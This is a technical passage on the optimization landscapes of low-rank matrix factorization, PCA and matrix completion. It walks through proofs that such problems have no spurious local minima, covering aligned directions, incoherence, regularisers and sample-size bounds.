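The eigenvector proof first finds every stationary point, but matrix completion needs a proof that assumes only that the gradient at a point U is zero. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017) gave such a proof in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*. They take a solution U\*, a matrix with U\*U\*ᵀ = M, and compute the curvature of the loss at U along the straight line to U\*. If U is stationary but not a solution, this curvature is negative, so U is not a local minimum. This assumes that the rank of M is at most r, the number of columns of U, since otherwise no exact solution exists.

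With two or more columns there are infinitely many solutions, and we have to examine the symmetry of the problem to find the one the line should lead to.

### Two kinds of rotation

"Rotational invariance" can mean two things. The first is factor rotation, which replaces U by UR, where R is an orthogonal r×r matrix. Since RRᵀ is the identity, (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ. Geometrically, the rows of U are points in r-dimensional space and the entries of UUᵀ are their dot products, which don't change when the space is rotated about the origin. For example, the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Rotating them clockwise by 45 degrees gives (3, −1)/√2 and (3, 1)/√2, which produce the same matrix.

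Any loss that depends on U only through UUᵀ has this symmetry. The PCA loss has it, and so does the matrix completion loss, which compares some of the entries of UUᵀ with the corresponding entries of M.

The second kind is a change of coordinates, which rotates the d-dimensional data space by replacing M with OMOᵀ and U with OU, where O is an orthogonal d×d matrix. The PCA loss stays the same because this rotation does not change the Frobenius norm. The problems for M and OMOᵀ are different, but their landscapes are rotated copies of each other. This is why the worked example with M = diag(3, 2, 1) covers every symmetric 3×3 matrix with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1.

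Tensor decomposition also allows a change of coordinates. Its objective, the sum of (aᵢ·u)⁴ over the components aᵢ, contains only dot products, and rotating the components and u together leaves these unchanged. Ma uses this to assume that the components of an orthogonal tensor are the coordinate directions. With d components, the objective is then u₁⁴ + … + u_d⁴.

Matrix completion does not allow us to rotate the coordinates, because the positions of the observed entries fix the axes. Suppose d = 1,000 and we observe each entry with probability 1 percent. Let M = zzᵀ, where z is a unit vector. If z = (1, 0, …, 0), only one of the million entries of M is nonzero, and with probability 99 percent we see only zeros. If all the coordinates of z are equal, every entry of M is 0.001, and each observation gives us information about z. A rotation turns one vector into the other, so for PCA these are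 the same problem, but matrix completion is nearly impossible for the first vector and easy for the second.

Rotational invariance alone doesn't rule out spurious local minima. The weighted approximation problem that Srebro and Jaakkola studied can have them, even though it has a larger symmetry because its loss depends only on the product of the two factors. Zhang and colleagues also warn that counterexamples with symmetry are easy to construct. The proof can use symmetry to choose which solution to aim at, but it must then use the form of the loss to show that the direction toward that solution improves the objective.

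### The set of solutions

If U\* is a solution, then the solutions are exactly the matrices U\*R with R orthogonal. When M has rank r, different matrices R give different solutions, so the solution set has the same shape as the set of orthogonal r×r matrices. For r = 2 this set consists of two closed curves, one for the rotations and one for the reflections. In general it has r(r − 1)/2 dimensions, which is 45 for r = 10. The loss is zero everywhere on the solution set, so the curvature at a solution is zero in the directions tangent to the set.

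For r = 1, the only orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1, so the solutions are the two points z and −z. If z has length 1, the curvature at either solution along a unit vector v is 2 + 2(z·v)², which is at least 2, so there are no flat directions and the two solutions are isolated.

In the earlier example with one column and M equal to the 2×2 identity matrix, the minima formed a circle because every rotation of the plane's coordinates leaves M unchanged and so maps minima to minima. Factor rotation is not the cause, since with one column it can only flip the sign.

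Rank-one PCA therefore already has isolated optima, which complicates a common explanation of why tensors are harder than matrices. Ma points out that the optima in tensor decomposition are isolated and so not rotationally invariant, whereas the techniques of linear algebra are "intrinsically rotational invariant". But isolated optima alone do not prevent the matrix proofs from working. The proof by Ge, Jin and Zheng requires that the solutions be the copies U\*R of a single solution under all orthogonal r×r matrices R. It works for r = 1, where there are only two such matrices, exactly as it does for r = 10.

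### Alignment

The choice of solution matters. Suppose M and U\* are both the 2×2 identity matrix, and U is the rotation by 45 degrees. Then UUᵀ = M, so U is already a solution and the direction of improvement must be zero. But U − U\* is not zero, and the straight line between U and U\* passes through points with a higher loss.

Ge, Jin and Zheng therefore use the solution closest to U. They choose the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖U − U\*R‖ and define

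Y = U\*R and Δ = U − Y.

In the example, Y = U and Δ = 0. Finding R is a classical task, the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an explicit solution. Expanding the square gives

‖U − U\*R‖² = ‖U‖² + ‖U\*‖² − 2 tr(UᵀU\*R),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The best R makes the last trace as large as possible. By the singular value decomposition, UᵀU\* = BDAᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and D is diagonal with no negative entries. Then tr(UᵀU\*R) = tr(D·AᵀRB). The matrix AᵀRB is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is at most the sum of the entries of D. It reaches this value when AᵀRB is the identity, that is, when R = ABᵀ. For this R,

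UᵀY = BDAᵀABᵀ = BDBᵀ.

Alignment therefore makes UᵀY a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. When U has one column, this means choosing the sign of z so that its angle with U is at most 90 degrees. The rest of the proof uses no other property of R.

### The curvature along the aligned direction

Let E = UUᵀ − M be the error. Since M = YYᵀ and Y = U − Δ,

M = UUᵀ − UΔᵀ − ΔUᵀ + ΔΔᵀ,

which rearranges to

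UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ = E + ΔΔᵀ.

The curvature formula from the proof for several columns, applied to the change Δ, is ‖UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ‖² + 2⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩. Substituting the line above turns it into

‖E + ΔΔᵀ‖² + 2⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ = ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² + ‖E‖² + 4⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩.

The last term can have either sign, but the gradient controls it. The gradient is 2EU, so

⟨∇f, Δ⟩ = 2⟨EU, Δ⟩ = ⟨E, UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ⟩ = ‖E‖² + ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩.

Solving for ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ and substituting gives the curvature identity:

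**curvature along Δ = ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3‖E‖² + 4⟨∇f, Δ⟩.**

This holds at every U, stationary or not. Δ need not have length 1, so dividing by ‖Δ‖² gives the curvature per unit length.

We can check the identity on the 1×1 example M = 1, where the second derivative is 6u² − 2. At u = 0 the solutions 1 and −1 are equally close, so we can choose Y = 1. Then Δ = −1, E = −1 and the gradient is zero, so the identity gives 1 − 3 = −2, which equals the second derivative, −2, times Δ² = 1. At u = 0.5 the gradient is −0.75, Δ = −0.5 and E = −0.75, so the identity gives 0.0625 − 1.6875 + 1.5 = −0.125, which equals the second derivative, −0.5, times Δ² = 0.25.

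We can check this with two columns, using M = diag(3, 2, 0) and the saddle where U has columns √3e₁ and 0. The nearest solution has columns √3e₁ and √2e₂, so Δ has columns 0 and −√2e₂. Both ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² and ‖E‖² are 4, so the curvature along Δ is 4 − 12 = −8. Dividing by ‖Δ‖² = 2 gives −4, which matches the eigenvector calculation for moving the zero column along e₂.

At a stationary point the gradient term vanishes. The proof is complete if ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² is always less than 3‖E‖² when E is not zero.

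### Why ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² is at most 2‖E‖²

Ge, Jin and Zheng prove this inequality by completing a square. The calculation is a little shorter with S = U + Y. Multiplying out shows that E = UUᵀ − YYᵀ = ½(ΔSᵀ + SΔᵀ), the matrix version of u² − y² = (u − y)(u + y).

1. Squaring this expression gives ‖E‖² = ½ tr(SᵀSΔᵀΔ) + ½ tr((ΔᵀS)²).
2. The matrix ΔᵀS equals UᵀU − YᵀY + (UᵀY − YᵀU). Because UᵀY is symmetric, the bracket is zero and ΔᵀS is symmetric. The trace of its square is then the sum of the squares of its entries, which is not negative, so the second term in step 1 is not negative either.
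3. Because UᵀY is symmetric, SᵀS = ΔᵀΔ + 4UᵀY. The first trace in step 1 is therefore ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² + 4 tr(UᵀYΔᵀΔ). Neither UᵀY nor ΔᵀΔ has a negative eigenvalue, and the trace of a product of two such symmetric matrices is never negative.

Together these steps give ‖E‖² ≥ ½‖ΔΔᵀ‖², which is the inequality.

At a stationary point, the curvature along Δ is thus at most 2‖E‖² − 3‖E‖² = −‖E‖². If UUᵀ differs from M, this is negative, so U is not a local minimum. This proves, without characterizing the stationary points, that every local minimum satisfies UUᵀ = M and is therefore global.

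Steps 2 and 3 use the full rotation group. Both need UᵀY to be symmetric, and step 3 also needs it to have no negative eigenvalues. We can guarantee these properties only if R ranges over all orthogonal matrices. In the 45-degree example, suppose we could only reorder the columns of U\* and flip their signs, as with the components of a tensor. Then setting R to the identity would give one of the closest available solutions. ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² would be about 0.69 while E was zero, so the inequality would fail.

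The constant 2 is the best possible. In rank one, if x and z are perpendicular and both have length 1, then ‖E‖² = 2 and ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² = ‖x − z‖⁴ = 4. This x is not a stationary point, since the gradient there is 2x and gradient descent shortens the vector. At exact stationary points the inequality is not tight. There, up to a rotation of the factor, U consists of some of the eigenvectors that make up U\*, and Δ consists of the missing ones with a minus sign. So ΔΔᵀ = −E, and the curvature is −2‖E‖², twice as negative as the proof requires.

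The proof needs a constant below 3 and has 2, and this slack makes it useful beyond PCA. The identity relies only on the loss being a squared length, so it still holds when the loss counts only a sample of the entries, with every inner product replaced by its sampled version. Sampling distorts the comparison between ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² and ‖E‖², but the slack lets the proof tolerate some distortion. Ge, Jin and Zheng use Δ as the direction for both the gradient and the Hessian. Earlier proofs for these problems used other directions, and the first one for matrix completion needed a different direction for each.

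### Points that are almost stationary

For a running time we also need the strict saddle property with its three numbers, which requires relating the error to the distance from the solutions. Ge, Jin and Zheng prove a second inequality for this. If σᵣ is the r-th largest eigenvalue of M, then

‖E‖² ≥ 2(√2 − 1)σᵣ‖Δ‖², or about 0.83σᵣ‖Δ‖².

Suppose the gradient at U has length at most ε. Then the term 4⟨∇f, Δ⟩ is at most 4ε‖Δ‖, so the curvature along Δ per unit length is at most −0.83σᵣ + 4ε/‖Δ‖. If U is at least 20ε/σᵣ away from every solution, the second term is at most 0.2σᵣ, and the curvature is below −0.6σᵣ. So every point has a gradient longer than ε, has a direction with curvature below −0.6σᵣ, or lies within 20ε/σᵣ of a solution.

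These numbers are conservative. For ½(u² − 1)², the general bound with ε = 0.01 ensures that points with a small gradient and no strong negative curvature lie within 0.2 of a minimum, while the direct calculation allowed a gradient of up to 0.5. But the general bound holds in any dimension and depends on M only through σᵣ.

If U has more columns than the rank of M, then σᵣ is zero and the second inequality gives no useful bound. The first still holds because it does not depend on the rank, so there are still no spurious minima. But the landscape is flatter near the solutions. In the extreme case where M is the 1×1 zero matrix, the loss is ½u⁴, whose second derivative at the minimum is zero. The distance from gradient descent's iterate to the minimum then shrinks like about 1/√t after t steps, rather than geometrically.

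With exactly r columns, the flat directions along the solution set do not slow gradient descent down, and alignment helps to show this too. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Convexity in Disguise*, study gradient descent that starts close to a solution. They add to the loss the term

p(U) = (λ/4)‖U\*ᵀU − UᵀU\*‖²,

with λ > 0. It is zero whenever U\*ᵀU is symmetric, so its value and its gradient both vanish at every aligned point. Before each step we can replace the current U by its aligned copy, because a factor rotation changes neither the loss nor the path of UUᵀ. A step of gradient descent on the loss is then also a step on the loss plus p. Near U\* this sum curves upwards in every direction, because p supplies the curvature that the loss lacks along the rotations. The distance to the solution set therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

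An algorithm could not compute p, which depends on the unknown U\*, but p is only used in the proof. When U has one column, p is identically zero because a 1×1 matrix is always symmetric, and no correction is needed because the solutions are isolated. The result holds only near a solution. When the loss is as well behaved as in PCA, the initial distance, relative to the size of U\*, must be at most of order 1/(κ√r), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M.

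### Rectangular matrices and the balancing term

Most tables of ratings are not symmetric, since their rows are viewers and their columns are films. The natural model is M ≈ UVᵀ, with two separate factors. This model has a larger symmetry, because replacing U with UG and V with V(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged for every invertible r×r matrix G. Even for r = 1 these pairs form a continuous family, since we can multiply u by any nonzero number and divide v by the same number.

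Ge, Jin and Zheng give the example U = diag(1/ε, ε) and V = diag(ε, 1/ε). The product UVᵀ is the identity for every ε, but the factors can be arbitrarily large. To apply the symmetric proof, they stack U on top of V to form a matrix W. WWᵀ has UUᵀ and VVᵀ as its diagonal blocks and UVᵀ and its transpose off the diagonal. The loss ‖UVᵀ − M‖² measures only the off-diagonal part. In the example, the loss is the same for ε = 1 and ε = 0.1, although the Frobenius norm of WWᵀ is about 2.8 in the first case and 141 in the second.

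The usual remedy is a balancing term, which penalises the difference between UᵀU and VᵀV:

f(U, V) = 2‖UVᵀ − M‖² + ½‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖².

The term is zero in the example for ε = 1 and about 10,000 for ε = 0.1. It does not raise the minimum value of the loss, because every M of rank at most r has a balanced factorisation, such as U\* = P√D and V\* = Q√D, where M = PDQᵀ is the singular value decomposition. The only solutions that remain are U\*R and V\*R with R orthogonal, so the remaining symmetry is again rotation of the factors.

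The weights 2 and ½ make the blocks fit together. Let W\* be the stack of U\* and V\*. Expanding the squares gives

f(U, V) = ½‖WWᵀ − W\*W\*ᵀ‖² + ‖U\*ᵀU − V\*ᵀV‖².

The first term is the symmetric PCA loss for the larger matrix W\*W\*ᵀ, to which the curvature identity applies. The second is an extra term, and the identity can accommodate any extra term. If we add a function Q to the loss and let ∇f stand for the gradient of the whole objective, the curvature along Δ gains the amount

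(curvature of Q along Δ) − 4⟨∇Q, Δ⟩.

Here Q = ‖U\*ᵀU − V\*ᵀV‖² is the squared length of a linear function of W that is zero at every solution W\*R. Its curvature along Δ and ⟨∇Q, Δ⟩ are therefore both 2Q, so the gain is 2Q − 8Q = −6Q ≤ 0. At a stationary point, the objective's curvature along Δ is thus at most −‖WWᵀ − W\*W\*ᵀ‖². Every local minimum therefore satisfies WWᵀ = W\*W\*ᵀ, and the off-diagonal block of this equation is UVᵀ = M.

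More recent work shows that the theorem does not need the balancing term. A lemma in *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (2026) states that if a pair U, V satisfies the first-order and second-order conditions for the loss without this term, then so does any balanced pair with the same product. When the product has full rank r, this holds because an invertible matrix G maps one pair to the other, and this map preserves the loss at every pair. Products of smaller rank require a separate argument.

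The balanced pair also satisfies both conditions for the loss with the balancing term, because that term reaches its minimum, zero, at every balanced pair. The product is therefore M, by the theorem for that loss.

*Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (2026) describes the term as artificial. It adds computation and seems to have little effect in practice, so practitioners often leave it out.

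The term still helps in proving how fast gradient descent converges. In the 1×1 case with M = 1, the loss 2(uv − 1)² has its minima along the curve uv = 1. Its largest curvature is 8 at (1, 1) but about 400 at (10, 0.1), so gradient descent is stable near the first point with step sizes up to almost 0.25, but near the second only with step sizes below about 0.005. No single step size works near all the solutions. For this reason some convergence proofs keep the term, such as the one in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (2026), which treats factors with more columns than the rank of M. Others, such as Cui and Xu's, avoid it by assuming a good starting point.

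### The price when M is not exactly low rank

Real data contain noise, and a covariance matrix usually has full rank. The eigenvector proof still applies, since it covers every symmetric M with no negative eigenvalues and every r. But the aligned proof needs an exact solution as its target. If M has rank above r, the best available target is Mᵣ, the part of M made from its r largest eigenvalues, and the remainder M − Mᵣ becomes another extra term in the loss.

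This time the extra term makes the proof harder, because it adds 6⟨UUᵀ, M − Mᵣ⟩ to the curvature along Δ, an amount between 0 and 6λᵣ₊₁‖Δ‖². The rest of the curvature is at most about −0.83λᵣ‖Δ‖², so these bounds guarantee a negative total only if λᵣ is more than about 7.25 times λᵣ₊₁. Ge, Jin and Zheng assume a factor of 15, which leaves enough negative curvature for the strict saddle property. For rectangular matrices they assume a factor of 30 between the corresponding singular values.

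The example M = diag(3, 2, 1) with one column shows how the aligned direction can fail when the gap is small. At the saddle √2e₂, the nearest best solutions are ±√3e₁, and choosing √3e₁ gives Δ = √2e₂ − √3e₁. The curvature is 8 along e₂ and −2 along e₁, so along Δ it is 2·8 − 3·2 = 10, which is positive even though the point is a saddle. Moving along Δ both adds the missing eigenvector, which contributes negative curvature, and removes the current one, which contributes a larger positive curvature. The eigenvector proof avoids this by moving only along e₁.

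For one column, the curvature along Δ at the stationary point from the second eigenvector is exactly −2(λ₁ − 2λ₂)(λ₁ + λ₂), so the aligned direction succeeds there only if λ₁ is more than twice λ₂. Part of the factor 15 therefore comes from loose estimates, but a proof using this direction still needs some gap between the eigenvalues, even though the theorem for PCA holds without one.

Ge, Jin and Zheng needed this result for robust PCA, where the gap is easy to ensure. Robust PCA recovers a low-rank matrix from data in which a small fraction of the entries contain gross errors. For any fixed guess at the errors, what remains is PCA on a matrix that is only approximately low rank. Their assumptions on the errors keep this matrix's r-th singular value above 0.99σᵣ and the next one below 0.01σᵣ, where σᵣ now denotes the r-th singular value of the true low-rank matrix, so the ratio is at least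 99. An ordinary data set whose eigenvalues decay gradually has no such gap, so only the eigenvector proof applies to it.

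## Matrix completion: from all entries to a random sample

In matrix completion the target M is a d×d matrix of rank r with no negative eigenvalues, so M = ZZᵀ for some d×r matrix Z, but we know only some of its entries. The standard model chooses them at random. Each entry Mᵢⱼ, together with its mirror image Mⱼᵢ, becomes known with probability p, independently of the rest. Let Ω be the set of known positions. The loss is the PCA loss with the unknown positions left out:

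f(U) = ½ Σ ((UUᵀ)ᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)², summed over (i, j) in Ω.

A low-rank matrix has far fewer degrees of freedom than entries. For d = 10⁶ and r = 10, Z has ten million entries, while M has a trillion, about half of them duplicates because M is symmetric. A sample with p = 0.00002 would contain about ten million distinct entries of M, the same as the number of entries in Z.

Most early theory of gradient descent on this loss assumed a starting point close to the solution, although random starting points worked well in practice. In *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2018, first appeared in 2016), Ge, Lee and Ma gave the first explanation of why random starts work in terms of the landscape. They proved that if the sample is large enough and the loss includes a small penalty on large rows, every local minimum satisfies UUᵀ = M.

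### Incoherence

Ma writes matrices like the one in the example with z = (1, 0, …, 0) as M = eⱼeⱼᵀ, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. As that example showed, a random sample usually misses the only nonzero entry of such a matrix. Recovery is then impossible, because the zero matrix would produce the same sample.

Incoherence rules out such cases. For M = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1, it requires that

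|zᵢ| ≤ μ/√d for every i.

The smallest possible μ is 1, which occurs only when every coordinate has size 1/√d. The vector eⱼ has μ = √d, the largest possible value. For d = 10⁶, a unit vector in a random direction has μ of about 5. For higher rank, Ge, Lee and Ma require every row of Z to have length at most μ/√d times the Frobenius norm of Z. This condition doesn't depend on which Z we choose, because rotating the factor leaves its row lengths unchanged.

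Many other papers apply the condition to the matrix whose columns are the r unit eigenvectors of M, requiring each row to have squared length at most μr/d. In rank one, this μ is the square of the μ above. Both equal 1 when all entries of the eigenvectors have the same absolute value.

### Why the eigenvector proof breaks

With all entries known and one column x, a zero gradient means Mx = ‖x‖²x, so x is an eigenvector. With a sample, row i of the same equation becomes

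Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ²,

where both sums run only over the known positions in row i. Each row therefore has its own partial sum of squares in place of the common factor ‖x‖².

In the film example from the beginning, the solution x = (2, 1) is not an eigenvector of the matrix of known entries. The known ratings are 4 and 2 in the first row and 2 in the second, so the left side of the equation is (10, 4). The partial sums of squares are 5 in the first row, where both entries are known, and 4 in the second. The equation holds, since (10, 4) = (5·2, 4·1), but (10, 4) is not a multiple of (2, 1).

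Without eigenvectors, the proof also loses the exact perpendicularity that it needs when it checks the curvature.

### Inequalities that survive sampling

Ge, Lee and Ma get around this by choosing a different kind of proof for the full matrix. They look for one in which every step is linear in the sample, meaning that it has the form

Σ Tᵢⱼ ≤ a, summed over (i, j) in Ω,

where the numbers Tᵢⱼ do not depend on Ω. If the Tᵢⱼ are bounded and p is not too small, the law of large numbers makes this sum close to p times the sum over all positions. An inequality of this form that holds for the full matrix then holds for the sample too, up to a small error.

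The optimality conditions have the right form. Write ⟨A, B⟩_Ω for the sum of AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ over the known positions and ‖A‖²_Ω for ⟨A, A⟩_Ω. Then, for any direction v,

slope of f along v = 2⟨xxᵀ − M, vxᵀ⟩_Ω,

curvature of f along v = ‖vxᵀ + xvᵀ‖²_Ω + 2⟨xxᵀ − M, vvᵀ⟩_Ω.

Both are linear in the sample as long as v does not otherwise depend on it. The eigenvector proof is not linear, because it solves an equation whose coefficients come from the sample and then substitutes the solution into the curvature.

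Incoherence matters because a sampled sum is reliable only if no single term dominates it. For example, with d = 1,000 and p = 0.01, suppose we estimate ‖zzᵀ‖² = 1 by ‖zzᵀ‖²_Ω/p. If all coordinates of z have the same size, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percent. If z = e₁, the estimate is 0 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01.

The proof needs a concentration theorem, that is, a bound on how far sampled sums stray from their expected values. Ge, Lee and Ma prove one for matrices of any rank. In rank one it takes the following form. With high probability, all matrices A = abᵀ and B = uvᵀ, whose four vectors have length at most 1 and no coordinate larger than 2μ/√d, satisfy

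|⟨A, B⟩_Ω/p − ⟨A, B⟩| ≤ ε, with ε of order μ²√(log d/(pd)).

The theorem has to cover all such matrices at once, because a stationary point x depends on the sample and a bound for one vector fixed in advance would not apply to it. For a fixed pair A and B, a standard inequality for sums of independent terms bounds the probability of a larger error by roughly exp(−ε²pd²/μ⁴). Ge, Lee and Ma then choose a finite set of about dᴼ⁽ᵈ⁾ representative vectors such that every allowed vector lies very close to one of them. For the error bound to hold for all of these vectors at once with high probability, ε²pd²/μ⁴ must exceed a multiple of d log d, which gives the stated ε.

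### The rank-one proof, with all entries and with a sample

Let M = zzᵀ, and let x be a local minimum with no coordinate larger than 2μ/√d. The proof uses the optimality conditions only in the directions x and z. In the table, ε ≤ 1/16 bounds the total sampling error in any one row of the matrix, after division by p and by factors of 2.

| Condition used | All entries known | Entries known with probability p |
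|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero slope along x | (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴ | (x·z)² and ‖x‖⁴ differ by at most ε |
| 2. No negative curvature along z | ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1, so ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3 | ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1 − ε, so ‖x‖² ≥ (1 − ε)/3 |
| 3. Rows 1 and 2 together | (x·z)² ≥ 1/9 | (x·z)² ≥ (1 − ε)²/9 − ε ≥ 1/32 |
| 4. Zero slope along z | (x·z)(‖x‖² − 1) = 0, so ‖x‖ = 1 | (x·z)(‖x‖² − 1) has size at most ε, so ‖x‖² is within 5.7ε of 1 |
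| 5. Row 1 again | (x·z)² = 1, so x = ±z | (x·z)² ≥ 1 − 12.4ε, so x is within 5.6√ε of z or −z |

Row 1 follows from multiplying the equation (xxᵀ − zzᵀ)x = 0 by x. In row 2 the curvature along z is

‖zxᵀ + xzᵀ‖² + 2⟨xxᵀ − zzᵀ, zzᵀ⟩ = 2‖x‖² + 4(x·z)² − 2,

and the bound on ‖x‖² follows because (x·z)² is at most ‖x‖². This row excludes the origin, which satisfies all the slope conditions but is not a minimum. Row 4 needs row 3, since the product could otherwise vanish because x is perpendicular to z. The last row in the full case uses the fact that two unit vectors with inner product 1 or −1 are equal or opposite.

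The concentration theorem covers only vectors of length at most 1, and x might be longer. If it is, rescaling x to length 1 shows that the error in row 1 is at most ε‖x‖⁴, so (x·z)² ≥ (1 − ε)‖x‖⁴. Because (x·z)² is at most ‖x‖², this gives ‖x‖² ≤ 1/(1 − ε). A stationary point therefore cannot have length much greater than 1, and the constants in the later rows barely change.

When ε = 0.0001, the last row implies that every such local minimum is within 0.056 of z or −z. No step uses eigenvectors, and each step in the right-hand column is the step to its left with an error added.

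### The penalty on large rows

The argument so far assumes that x has no large coordinates, but gradient descent could reach a point that has one. The sampled loss constrains x poorly at such points. If the diagonal position (i, i) is unknown, the loss at x = teᵢ is the same for every number t, because xxᵀ is zero at every known position.

Ge, Lee and Ma therefore add a regulariser, a term that penalises undesirable values of the parameters. In rank one it is λR(x), where

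R(x) = Σᵢ max(|xᵢ| − α, 0)⁴ and α = 10μ/√d.

R is zero unless some coordinate exceeds α. No coordinate of z does, so z still has loss zero and remains a global minimum. Ge, Lee and Ma use the fourth power so that the second derivatives of R change smoothly, which the guarantees for escaping saddle points require.

The regulariser keeps every stationary point incoherent. Let xᵢ be the largest coordinate of a stationary point, take it to be positive, and suppose it exceeds 2α. Row i of the condition for a zero gradient is

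2 Σⱼ zᵢzⱼxⱼ = 2xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ² + 4λ(xᵢ − α)³,

with both sums over the known positions in row i. With high probability there are at most 2pd of these. Each product zᵢzⱼ is at most μ²/d, and each xⱼ is at most xᵢ, so the left side is at most 4pμ²xᵢ. The first term on the right is not negative, and the second is at least ½λxᵢ³ because xᵢ − α is more than half of xᵢ. Therefore xᵢ² ≤ 8pμ²/λ. If λ = μ²p/α², this means that xᵢ is at most about 2.8α. The left side grows in proportion to xᵢ and the penalty's gradient grows like its cube, so the two can balance only when xᵢ is moderate.

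The regulariser also adds terms to the conditions used in the rank-one argument, so Ge, Lee and Ma have to show that these terms do not invalidate the proof.

- **Curvature.** They test the curvature along z with some coordinates set to zero, namely those where |xᵢ| exceeds α. The regulariser has no curvature in this direction. If ‖x‖ ≤ 1, at most 1/α² = d/(100μ²) coordinates of x are that large, and these positions hold at most 1 percent of the squared length of z. The shortened direction therefore works almost as well as z. If ‖x‖ is more than 1, the lower bound on ‖x‖ holds anyway.
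- **Slope.** Wherever |xᵢ| exceeds α, it is at least ten times |zᵢ|. Since ‖x‖ is not small, coordinate i of the full gradient then has the same sign as xᵢ, and so does the regulariser's gradient. The two cannot cancel, so if their sum is close to zero, each of them is too.

These steps place x near z or −z but not exactly there. For the last part Ge, Lee and Ma adapt a result by Ruoyu Sun and Zhi-Quan Luo about the region around the solution. Let δ = x − z, a = zδᵀ + δzᵀ and b = δδᵀ. Then xxᵀ − M = a + b, and the slope of the unpenalised loss along δ is

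⟨a + b, a + 2b⟩_Ω ≥ ‖a‖²_Ω + 2‖b‖²_Ω − 3‖a‖_Ω‖b‖_Ω.

As δ shrinks, a shrinks in proportion to δ and b in proportion to its square. The first term therefore dominates close enough to z, and the slope is positive unless δ = 0. The regulariser's contribution to this slope is never negative, so z is the only stationary point in its neighbourhood.

Because of this last part, ε only needs to be a small constant, and the required sample size does not grow with the desired accuracy. The resulting theorem is that if p is at least a constant times μ⁶(log d)^1.5/d, then with high probability z and −z are the only points that satisfy both optimality conditions. This remains true if we allow slightly negative curvature, down to −0.1p.

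### Rank r

For rank r, the regulariser acts on the row lengths ‖Uᵢ‖ instead of single coordinates. Ge, Lee and Ma extended their proof to this case, and a year later Ge, Jin and Zheng gave a simpler proof based on the aligned direction Δ. Ge, Jin and Zheng divide the data part of the loss by p so that the sampled loss has the same scale as the full one. Their proof has three steps.

**Stationary points are incoherent.** The argument used for the largest coordinate also applies to the longest row, and it shows that every stationary point has rows of squared length at most of order (μr)^1.5 κσ₁/d. Here σ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of M, and κ is the ratio of σ₁ to the r-th eigenvalue σᵣ. The rows of the true factor have squared length at most μrσ₁/d, so the bound for stationary points is weaker by a factor of κ√(μr), or about 6 when r = 10, κ = 2 and μ = 1.

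**The curvature of the sampled loss behaves like that of the full loss.** The curvature identity for Δ also holds for the sampled loss, with its norms restricted to the known positions and divided by p. If p is at least of order μ³r⁴κ⁴ log d/d, concentration theorems for incoherent matrices show that the data part of the curvature along Δ is at most −0.3σᵣ‖Δ‖² at a stationary point.

**The regulariser adds little positive curvature.** Like any extra term in the loss, the regulariser Q changes the curvature along Δ by its own curvature minus 4⟨∇Q, Δ⟩. For a row several times longer than α, the gradient term outweighs the curvature term, so the change is negative. For a row only somewhat longer than α, the change can be positive, but it is at most of order λα²‖Δᵢ‖², where Δᵢ is the corresponding row of Δ. Ge, Jin and Zheng choose λα² to be a small multiple of σᵣ, so the total curvature along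 Δ stays negative.

Together, these steps show that every stationary point with UUᵀ ≠ M has a direction of strictly negative curvature. Ge, Jin and Zheng also prove the strict saddle property, which gives polynomial running times from any starting point. They extend the result to rectangular matrices by adding the balancing term.

*Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (2025) finds the same pattern in a decade of work on low-rank problems. Researchers first analyse a base case exactly, then prove that the landscape remains benign under small changes, such as partial observation or mild noise. In completion, the change is small only for matrices whose weight is spread over many entries, and the regulariser restricts the problem to these. The positions of the known entries also matter, because completion has many spurious minima for some non-random sets of positions.

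*One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples* (2026) uses the same regulariser, and the same argument that stationary points have short rows, in a setting with far fewer known entries. The loss there needs extra weights because diagonal and off-diagonal entries appear in the sample at different rates.

### Noisy entries

Real ratings contain noise. Suppose we observe M + N instead of M, where the entries of N are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. Exact recovery is then impossible because two nearby matrices can produce the same observations, but Ge, Lee and Ma prove that every local minimum satisfies ‖UUᵀ − M‖ ≤ ε when p is large enough.

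The noise affects the proof's bound on the size of the observed entries and its conditions on the gradient and the curvature. In the two conditions, it appears in sums such as ⟨N, A⟩_Ω, where independent errors mostly cancel. As a result, if Z is scaled so that ‖Z‖² = r, the conclusions hold for σ up to about μ²r/(d√log d), which is close to the largest size an entry of M can have.

For d = 10⁶, r = 10, μ = 1 and ten equal eigenvalues, a typical entry of M has size 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the theorem allows a noise level of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so each observation may contain nearly as much noise as signal. But p must grow like 1/ε², and in this example it must be at least 0.5/ε², ignoring constants. An error of 10 percent of ‖M‖ would require p to be about 5, which is impossible because p is a probability, so at this size the theorem guarantees only crude accuracy.

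Ge, Jin and Zheng instead treat the effect of noise on the loss as an extra term, like the regulariser, and bound its contribution to the curvature along Δ.

### How many entries the theorems need

The sample sizes in these theorems grow quickly with the rank. Take d = 10⁶, r = 10, κ = 2 and μ = 1, and ignore constants. Ge, Jin and Zheng's condition becomes

p ≥ 1³ · 10⁴ · 2⁴ · 13.8/10⁶ ≈ 2.2.

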